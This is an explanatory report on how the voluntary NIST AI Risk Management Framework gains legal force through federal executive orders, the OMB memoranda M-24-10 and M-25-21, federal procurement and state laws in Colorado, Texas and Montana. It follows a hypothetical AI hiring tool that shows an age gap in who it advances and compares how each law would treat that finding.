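# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in US Law, Executive Policy and Federal Procurement

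## What the framework is and how a voluntary document gains legal force

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guidance document on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. Organizations in any industry that design, build or use AI systems can follow it, but it is voluntary. NIST does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine anyone for ignoring its advice.

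Presidents, federal agencies and state legislatures have nonetheless cited the AI RMF in binding texts. Of the two best-known examples, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, in January 2025, and Colorado's legislature repealed SB 24-205 in May 2026, before it took effect. The remaining references differ a lot in strength, usually because of a few words in the citing text.

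### The 2020 Act and version 1.0

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as Division E of Public Law 116-283, the annual defense authorization (govinfo, 2020). Under the Act, the director of NIST "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" (Justia, *2021 US Code*, 2021).

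The word "shall" in that sentence binds only the director, so a company that doesn't use the AI RMF violates nothing in the Act. Even the director's duty is loosely worded, since Congress wrote "shall work to develop" rather than "shall develop". Congress set a two-year deadline, which NIST missed by 25 days when it released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. The words "periodically update" also mean that Congress expected revisions from the start, regardless of who was president.

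Some of the companies that would use the framework liked that it was voluntary. House Science Committee Democrats' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) quotes Workday, which sells human-resources software, as saying it was "particularly pleased" that the bill required NIST to produce a voluntary framework. NIST then drafted the text in public. It issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

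The framework has two parts. The first explains how to think about risk, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of explanatory slides, defines as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This part also describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is accurate and consistent, safe, and resistant to attacks and failures. Someone is accountable for it and open about how it works, and users can understand its outputs. It also protects privacy and is fair, which includes controlling harmful bias.

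### The four functions in a hiring case

The second part, which NIST calls the Core, contains the practical instructions. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) lists 72 subcategories.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI tool to score job applications, and only the top scorers reach its recruiters. The govern function covers the whole organization and every stage of its work with AI. To address the first item, GOVERN 1.1, the retailer could record the employment and discrimination laws that apply to the tool. The other three functions can apply to one system at a particular stage of its life. Under map, the retailer writes down whom the tool could hurt, such as parents whose résumés show a gap of several years. Under measure, it compares the shares of women and men that the tool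 passes on, and keeps the figures. Under manage, it acts on what it found. It might stop using the tool for warehouse jobs, where the shares differ most, and have people read those applications instead.

If the tool is a language model that summarizes résumés, NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is also relevant. The profile, released on July 26, 2024, applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes risks particular to these systems and proposes actions to address them. One risk is confabulation, NIST's term for confidently stated false output, such as a summary that lists a degree the applicant never earned.

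The profile originated in Executive Order 14110. NIST released four draft publications under the order in April 2024. It added companion documents to the framework and left the text of version 1.0 unchanged, although the headline of the National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) implied that the framework itself had changed. The profile outlasted the order, and NIST's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed it in June 2026.

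### What the AI RMF lacks as a legal test

Suppose the retailer's figures show that the tool advances 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women. The retailer has followed the AI RMF on that item by measuring and documenting the results. It must still decide whether a gap of that size is acceptable, because the AI RMF does not prescribe risk tolerance, which Techopedia explains as the level of risk that an organization is willing to accept.

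The AI RMF has no numerical pass mark, unlike the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under those hiring guidelines, agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer's ratio is 30 to 40, or 75 percent, which is below that threshold.

The framework also requires no particular outcome. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a risk management process with no fixed set of controls, which lets each organization adapt it. That flexibility is sensible in a manual, since a hospital and a carmaker face different dangers, but it is awkward for a judge. Two companies can both work through all four functions in good faith, and one can still end up with a tool that treats applicants badly.

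No official body checks whether organizations follow the AI RMF. Modulos, a vendor of AI governance software, states that NIST does not certify organizations or products against the framework, and *NIST AI RMF 101*, from the consultancy CompliancePoint, also reports that no formal certification exists. Their agreement carries some weight because both firms work in a trade that would profit from an official certificate. Companies instead rely on self-attestation, their own statement that they follow the framework.

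Saxton's list illustrates how such statements are made. It compares the 72 items with a private set of AI controls and reports a direct counterpart for 47 and a partial one for 25. Saxton drafted the matches with AI assistance on November 9, 2026 and reviewed them the next day. Saxton discloses this in the list and gives a confidence level for each match. But another reader could sort the same items differently, and NIST offers no procedure for deciding who is right.

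ISO/IEC 42001 differs on this last point, because an outside auditor can examine an organization against its clauses and issue a certificate. It is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. A timeline Schlenoff presented in a 2026 keynote for the US standards body ANSI dates it to December 2023, eleven months after the AI RMF. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and sets requirements for the auditors.

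The certificate shows that an auditor found the retailer's management system in order, but not that the scoring tool is fair. It still has some value in a dispute because it is dated and names someone other than the defendant. NIST publishes crosswalks, which are tables that match the terms of the AI RMF to those of other frameworks. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore reuse much of its paperwork for the AI RMF, although the certificate is not a NIST certificate.

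### The revision that NIST has not finished

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. One is to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

How much of the document the instruction would change depends on how broadly NIST reads it. Read literally, it applies to certain words. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has a whole category, GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which would presumably be removed or renamed. The executive summary mentions the environment and the planet but does not name climate change. A broader reading could also affect the seventh characteristic of trustworthy AI, fairness with harmful biases managed, and with it the comparison of men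 and women in the hiring example. The Action Plan's wording does not settle which reading applies, and NIST has not yet published a text that does.

The agency's public statements since then all describe unfinished work:

- On March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in a slide presentation that a "Revised NIST AI RMF" was among the products still to come.
- On April 7 it released a concept note for a new profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note proposes an addition to the AI RMF and leaves version 1.0 alone.
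- In June its main page on the framework carried the sentence "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised."
- In August the online resource center that NIST runs for users of the framework still described a revised version as in progress.

NIST has published much else on AI in the meantime, including three drafts that are easy to mistake for the revision but do not replace any part of the AI RMF. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which is a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, a separate and older document (NIST, 2025). In August 2026, it released NIST AI 200-2, a draft method for designing tests of AI systems (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The most recent, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is a draft from November 9, 2026, that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defenses against them. It starts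 a new edition of an earlier NIST series on such attacks.

President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", has added to the confusion. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

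Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, published in January 2023, is still the current version in December 2026. A law or contract that cites the framework today refers to that text. Whether it will later refer to the revised version depends on whether its drafters fixed a version number, wrote "latest version" or didn't specify a version.

### Five routes to legal force

The AI RMF has no legal force of its own, so any force must come from another legal text or a court. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes four of the five routes below. The fifth is government contracts.

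- A duty to consider it. A statute or executive order can require a company or an agency to take the AI RMF into account when it sets up its own risk program. A duty to consider is weaker than a duty to comply, because whoever owes it may look at the framework and reasonably do something else.
- A defense or presumption for those who follow it. Lawmakers leave companies free to ignore the AI RMF but give those that follow it a better position if someone sues, as Texas does.
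- A duty to disclose. Developers of the largest models in California, for example, must publish how they use recognized standards, so a company can break the law through what it says or omits about them.
- A term of a government contract. An agency can write the AI RMF into the conditions of a purchase, and a supplier that departs from it then risks a claim for breach of contract.
- Evidence of reasonable care in court. Even where no statute mentions the AI RMF, a party to a negligence case can offer it to show what a careful company would have done, and the court decides how much that counts.

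Fryc's conclusion that frameworks such as the AI RMF are becoming "de facto legal requirements" is too strong for most of this list. The two decisions cited for the general rule on industry standards and negligence, from 2000 and 2012, predate the AI RMF. They support the prediction that a court would admit the framework as evidence, but that would not make following it a legal requirement.

The second route is the safe harbor, a term lawyers use for any rule that protects people who meet a stated condition. The term covers two quite different mechanisms. An affirmative defense is a set of facts that, if the defendant proves them, defeats liability even when the violation is shown. A rebuttable presumption is something a court takes as true until the other side proves otherwise.

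If a state attorney general sues the retailer over its scoring tool under a statute with an affirmative defense, the attorney general must first prove the violation. The retailer can then escape liability by proving that it followed the AI RMF and met the statute's other requirements for the defense. If the evidence on the defense is evenly balanced, the retailer loses.

A statute might instead presume that a company that follows the AI RMF has used reasonable care. The retailer must still prove that it followed the framework. Once it does, the attorney general must prove that the retailer was nonetheless careless, and if the evidence on carelessness is evenly balanced, the retailer now prevails on that issue. This is a considerable advantage because experts disagree about what careful testing looks like.

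Both mechanisms first require deciding whether the company really followed the AI RMF, but the document sets no standard for passing. The retailer would have to present its own records: the list of laws, the notes on who might be harmed, the pass rates for men and women, and the decision about the warehouse jobs. It could also hire an outside expert to review them. The attorney general could hire another expert to argue that the same records show the retailer measured a problem and then did too little about it.

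## Executive orders, agency rules and bills in Congress

Federal policy on the AI RMF has come mostly from the White House, through executive orders and through memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. OMB, the White House budget office, writes memoranda that turn those instructions into detailed rules agencies must follow. Neither orders nor memoranda bind private companies directly, and a new president can withdraw both without Congress's approval.

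### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It names the AI RMF in six places:

- In section 2(d), on civil rights, Biden credited the framework as one of the "important steps that have already been taken". He ordered nothing there.
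- Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) required NIST to write "a companion resource" to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days. NIST met the deadline on its last day with the Generative AI Profile. The profile describes 12 risks, according to NIST (2024), and nobody outside NIST had a duty to use it.
- Section 4.3(a)(iii) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to "incorporate as appropriate" the AI RMF into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.
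- Section 10.1(b)(iv) required OMB to set minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI, and credited the AI RMF as one source of them.
- Section 11(b)(iii) required the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that US work with allies on AI standards was "guided by principles set out in" the AI RMF and a national standards strategy.
- Section 11(c)(i) required the State Department and the US Agency for International Development to publish a playbook for AI in global development that drew on the framework's principles and best practices.

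None of these provisions required companies to follow the AI RMF. The infrastructure guidelines came closest because Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave White House officials 240 days from their completion to coordinate agencies' work on steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or other action. A power company could then have faced a binding rule based partly on the AI RMF. The Department of Homeland Security published the guidelines in April 2024 and arranged them under the framework's four functions. Under the order's timetable, the 240 days ran out in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office, and the plan to make the guidelines mandatory ended with the order.

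The preparatory work was also incomplete. Biden had told the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed those assessments in December 2024 and found that none fully measured both how likely a harm was and how large it would be. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two, so the agencies had not completed a basic step in the method that Biden wanted infrastructure owners to use.

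### M-24-10 and its minimum practices

OMB carried out section 10.1(b) of Biden's order on March 28, 2024, by issuing M-24-10, a memorandum with the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum covered nearly all executive agencies, including the independent regulators that the order had left out. It excluded AI used as part of national security systems and exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

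The strictest rules covered two classes of AI use. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if the output produced an action or served as a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed 14 groups of uses that it presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The lists included controlling dams, moving robots, screening tenants and making recommendations about child custody.

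If a federal agency had bought the retailer's scoring tool for its own hiring, OMB would have presumed the tool to be rights-impacting, because its list of such uses includes pre-employment screening. The agency's chief AI officer could have decided that the tool did not meet the definition, but would have had to document a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The officer could not have delegated that decision.

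M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both classes. Before using an AI tool, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the tool in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it, have people review its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks and train the staff who worked with it. It also had to decide which actions needed extra human oversight and publish a plain-language description of the tool.

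Six more practices applied to rights-impacting AI. The agency had to check whether the tool worked worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities and keep monitoring for discrimination. It had to notify people when use of the AI led to a decision against them. Where practicable, it also had to offer them human review and a way to opt out of the AI. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions, a requirement the AI RMF does not contain.

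Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI in question. OMB could extend the deadline once for a particular use, by up to a year, if the agency applied before October 15. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency then had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, publish a summary.

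### How M-24-10 referred to the framework

None of this required agencies to use the AI RMF. OMB named the framework in one passage of section 5(c), which described the minimum practices as a baseline that might miss some risks. To fill the gaps, agencies "are encouraged to promote and to incorporate, as appropriate, additional best practices". OMB's examples of sources for these practices included the AI RMF, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a White House statement of principles from 2022), international standards and a set of labor practices for employers. A footnote identifies the framework as version 1.0.

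OMB also encouraged, but did not require, agencies to include "relevant NIST standards" in contracts for generative AI. It defined those standards by citing sections of Biden's order. One of those sections led to the Generative AI Profile, so the phrase probably includes the profile.

OMB also used the verb "encourage" when it answered public comments on the draft. Some commenters wanted each agency's compliance plan to name the official responsible for every part of it. OMB declined in its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), but encouraged agencies to keep such records internally, as the AI RMF recommends.

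Biden's order listed six practices as "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI RMF: public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice that AI is in use, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to follow some version of all six. The AI RMF therefore influenced what agencies had to do, but the memorandum did not make the framework itself mandatory, and an agency could comply fully without consulting it.

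### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

M-24-10 stayed in force after the order was revoked, and it had a separate legal basis. When a commenter had doubted OMB's power to make agencies stop using AI, OMB had cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and its older authority over federal information technology. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. OMB replaced it slightly late, on April 3, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

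M-25-21 does not mention the AI RMF or NIST. OMB removed the sentence that had referred agencies to the AI RMF for ideas, without giving a reason, but kept much of the text around it. The new section 4(a) still calls the minimum practices "an initial baseline for managing risk" and still encourages agencies to look for further risks and develop their own practices. The administration had not rejected the framework, since the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising it and left it in place.

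OMB merged the two old classes into one, high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The new list of uses presumed to be high-impact has 15 groups. Election systems, emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody are no longer on it, although the general definition could still cover some of these.

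The presumption in M-25-21 is also narrower. M-24-10's presumption covered a listed use if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21's applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. If the hiring agency's recruiters read every application and treat the tool's score as one factor among many, the tool would probably have been presumed to affect rights under M-24-10, and the agency would have had to rebut the presumption. The presumption in M-25-21 might not apply.

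The minimum practices compare as follows. The last five rows applied only to rights-impacting AI under M-24-10.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data quality | Similar topics, plus costs, a schedule for reassessment and a signature accepting the risk |
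| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Unacceptable risk | Reduce it or stop using the AI | Reduce it or stop using the AI |
| Staff training | Required | Required |
| Human oversight | Required for decisions with significant effects | Required, as suits the use |
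| Public notice | Plain-language description, and notice to people affected | No such practice, though agencies still publish an inventory of AI uses |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, reduce them and keep monitoring | No separate practice; assessment and monitoring cover unlawful discrimination |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
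| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opting out | Required where practicable | Dropped |

Of the six practices that Biden drew from the Blueprint and the AI RMF, agencies must still check data quality, monitor systems in use and offer human review. Public consultation has been reduced to a way to send feedback. Telling people that AI is in use is no longer a minimum practice. The duty on discrimination is narrower. M-24-10 required an agency using an AI hiring tool to compare how well it worked for men and for women. M-25-21 requires the agency to describe any data on protected groups and the tool's possible effects on civil rights, but does not expressly require that comparison.

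Biden's order did not specify which practice came from which document. But notice and human alternatives are headings in the Blueprint, while testing, documentation and monitoring closely match the AI RMF's map, measure and manage functions. Judging by these similarities, the change removed more of the Blueprint's practices than the AI RMF's.

### What agencies must do under M-25-21

Agencies had been required to have their earlier practices in place by December 2024, but OMB's M-25-21 gave them until April 3, 2026 to document the new set. They had to publish compliance plans by September 30, 2025. The large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to produce an AI strategy by that date.

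An agency can still adopt the AI RMF in such a plan, because OMB encourages agencies to keep their own AI principles and practices. That commitment is internal policy, which the agency's leadership can change. OMB can ask for proof that the agency follows the seven minimum practices, but it has no reason under M-25-21 to ask about the AI RMF. A plan that cites the framework is therefore better evidence of how the agency organizes its work than of an outside requirement to use it.

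The new memorandum also makes it easier for agencies to avoid the practices. The grounds for waiving a practice are the same, but pilot programs are now exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots "where practicable". Officials other than the chief AI officer can now also decide that a listed use is not high-impact, provided they notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must still report such decisions to OMB and, where law and policy allow, publish a summary of each with the reasons. OMB set no maximum number of users or months for pilots, so the effect of the exemption depends largely on how agencies use it.

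An applicant rejected by the agency's tool could not sue under either memorandum, but would still have whatever claims employment law provides. OMB wrote in both memoranda that they govern agencies' own use of AI and create no rights for the public, and Biden had put a similar clause in his order. OMB is responsible for enforcing the memoranda. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

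### A mandate in statute

In November 2023, days after Biden issued his order, Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version in January 2024. The bill would have required agencies to use the AI RMF when managing AI risks, whereas OMB later only encouraged them to use it. Neither chamber passed the bill, and both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

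The best argument for such a law is that OMB dropped its recommendation of the AI RMF three months later, without a vote or a public explanation. It kept the annual inventories of AI uses and the published compliance plans, both of which Congress had required. If Congress had also required agencies to use the AI RMF, OMB could not have removed that duty by memorandum.

Suppliers might also benefit. Commenters on M-24-10 asked for a "do once, use many" approach, in which a vendor would fill in one form that every agency accepted. A common framework would at least let agencies ask their questions in the same terms.

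OMB reasonably described AI risk as "heavily context dependent" and gave the example of a tool that summarizes text, which needs different tests in different settings. One form could hardly cover them all. The AI RMF is flexible enough to allow for such differences, but an agency required to use it could record a serious problem and keep using the system. By contrast, both OMB memoranda require agencies to stop using a system when they cannot reduce its risk enough.

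Congress would also have to specify which version of the framework a mandate covers. If it required agencies to use the framework as NIST updates it, a president could change what agencies must do by directing NIST to revise the document, as the Action Plan has done. If Congress specified version 1.0, agencies would be bound to a text from January 2023, when they had little experience with generative AI.

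These objections count against the 2023 bill more than against legislation in general. The duties that would most protect a job applicant are to test a tool, to offer human review and to stop using the tool if it cannot be made safe enough. Congress could put those duties into law and let agencies choose the AI RMF or another method for meeting them. It would then have to settle details it has so far left to OMB, including how much risk is too much.

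## State laws that cite the framework

State legislatures can bind private companies directly, which presidents cannot do through orders to federal agencies. Colorado, Texas and Montana have all passed laws that apply to private companies and cite the AI RMF or its Generative AI Profile. Colorado's law went furthest, but the legislature has since abandoned that approach.

### Colorado's SB 24-205

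The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered high-risk AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It cited the AI RMF in a duty for deployers and in a defense available to anyone the attorney general sued.

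Section 6-1-1703(2) required a deployer to run a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Reasonableness also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data. Fryc describes this as "mandating adherence", which is too strong, because a deployer could have rejected some of the AI RMF's practices as unsuitable for a company of its size and still had a reasonable program. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need a program.

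The program also helped a deployer qualify for a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care if the attorney general sued. To qualify, the deployer had to follow any rules the attorney general had written and comply with all of section 6-1-1703, which also required yearly impact assessments, notices to consumers and a way to appeal.

The affirmative defense was in section 6-1-1706(3). A defendant had to meet both of these conditions:

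- It discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, through adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), or through an internal review.
- It was "otherwise in compliance" with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognized framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated.

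The deployer's duty listed the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives, but the defense joined them with "and". FindLaw reprints the section with the same word. To use the defense, a company that followed only the AI RMF would have had to argue that it counted as "another" framework, even though the defense already named it, or ask the attorney general to designate it. The legislature may have meant "or", but courts usually start from the words of a statute, so a careful company would have prepared to comply with both frameworks.

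The defendant had to prove all this. The defense applied only against the attorney general, who alone could enforce SB 24-205, so a defendant could not use it against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 and almost immediately promised to revise it. According to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed in two legislative sessions in 2025. The legislature then delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

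On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over its AI anti-discrimination law. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The National Law Review describes the department's action as the first such challenge. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration needed a court or Congress to do it.

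According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, the department alleged that the disclosure rules compelled speech, that the discrimination rules made companies take race and sex into account, and that compliance was too burdensome. No court ruled on these claims before the legislature acted. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would temporarily not enforce the law.

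Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review. The law does not mention the AI RMF, and it contains no duty of reasonable care, no risk program and no defense for following a framework. Under section 6-1-1709, complying with the law is no defense to a violation of any other law.

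Federal pressure continued after Colorado passed the narrower law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal still named the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after Polis signed the replacement.

In practice, SB 24-205 was dead before it took effect, and lawyers usually describe it that way. The legislature passed the repeal before June 30, but section 5 of the new act delays the repeal until January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, the old law has therefore been in effect since the summer. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, even cites a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as a source of its authority.

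The gap has had little practical effect because of the April order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which bars Weiser from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI had yet to file that motion. The order also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

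The law firms disagree about xAI's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at June 11, while McDermott counts 28 days from the final adoption of the state's rules. If McDermott is right and the order still stands in January, the first violations of the new law will probably be protected too. Weiser's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026) objects in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding.

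Some 2026 guides to Colorado's AI law are wrong. The replacement law neither requires risk programs nor offers a defense for following the AI RMF, although Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, tells compliance teams that it does both. A judge had already suspended enforcement six weeks before Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) announced the country's first real AI enforcement deadline. A company that adopted the AI RMF mainly to qualify for Colorado's defense should not expect that defense to help it.

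### Texas and the limits of compliance

Texas's HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits certain AI practices, such as developing a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but does not require companies to have a risk program. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

The common summary, which Fryc repeats, is that companies have an affirmative defense if they comply with the AI RMF. The codified text, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), is narrower. Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if another person used its system in a prohibited way, or if the defendant discovers the violation through one of these routes:

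- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

Compliance with the Profile is therefore not a defense by itself, because the company must also discover the violation. Compliance matters under this provision only when the company discovers the violation through an internal review. A company that discovers it through testing is protected even if it does not follow the Profile.

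The summary also names the wrong document. The Texas legislature cited the Generative AI Profile, although the AI RMF itself would almost certainly count as another recognized framework. Texas law has a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care, but that presumption applies to all defendants, whether or not they follow a framework.

It is also unclear when a company would need the protection. Several of the law's main prohibitions, including the one on discrimination, require intent, so a company whose tool discriminates by accident has not violated that rule and does not need the protection. It might help a large employer that discovers that one of its managers set up a tool to screen people out on purpose, but this is rare compared with accidental bias.

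The AI RMF may be more useful to a Texas company earlier in a case, when the attorney general can follow up a consumer complaint by demanding a system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. A company that has carried out the framework's measure function should already have most of this information.

### Montana's duty to consider

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act of 2025, applies when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Legislature, 2025) requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognized framework.

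This is a weak duty. The section joins the alternatives with "or", so an operator can use another recognized framework instead of the AI RMF. The operator must write the policy "after deploying the system", when a mistake could have already cut off someone's power or water. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the section. The legislature misnumbered the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001.

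### One finding under three laws

Suppose the retailer from the earlier hiring example has stores in Colorado and Texas. An internal review finds that its scoring tool advances 30 percent of applicants under 40 but only 18 percent of those 40 or older. Nobody intended this difference, which arose because the tool had learned to favor recent graduates.

If Colorado's SB 24-205 had been enforceable, the retailer could have violated it without intending to discriminate, because the law covered unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. Once it discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had at most 90 days to notify the attorney general. To use the defense, it would have had to cure the problem and prove that it otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted substitute. The law did not define "cure", so retraining the tool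 might have been enough, or the retailer might also have had to reconsider the older people it had already rejected.

SB 26-189 sets out the retailer's duties to the individual applicant but does not require the retailer to run the review, report the age gap or fix it. The retailer must give notice before it uses the tool and explain the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection. In an example from the August draft rules, an employer tells a candidate that the automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The applicant can then correct a wrong employment date, though not the score itself, and can request a review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. The retailer must offer this human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

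The age gap could still violate Colorado's separate anti-discrimination law. If it did, the court would divide fault between the retailer and the tool's developer. Following the AI RMF gives the retailer no defense under SB 26-189.

In Texas, the figures alone would not be enough for the attorney general to win under HB 149, because the law says that a disparate impact (worse results for a protected group) does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for younger staff. If the retailer read the review and kept using the tool unchanged, the attorney general could also cite that as evidence of intent, although a court might see it as indifference.

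If such an email existed, the retailer might do better to call its comparison of age groups "testing", because it would then not have to show that it followed any framework. If a court called the same work an "internal review process", the retailer would need to prove substantial compliance with the Profile, which is poorly suited to a scoring tool, or with another framework such as the AI RMF.

The penalties also differ. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum under SB 26-189 at $20,000 per violation. Both the old and new laws rely on the same consumer protection act.

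| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the age gap alone a violation? | Possibly, if the impact is unlawful and the retailer was careless | No | No |
| Chance to cure | Only as part of the defense | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; none required for knowing or repeated violations; ends in 2030 | 60 days before any lawsuit |
| Role of the AI RMF | Part of the duty and the defense | None | Can support protection after an internal review |
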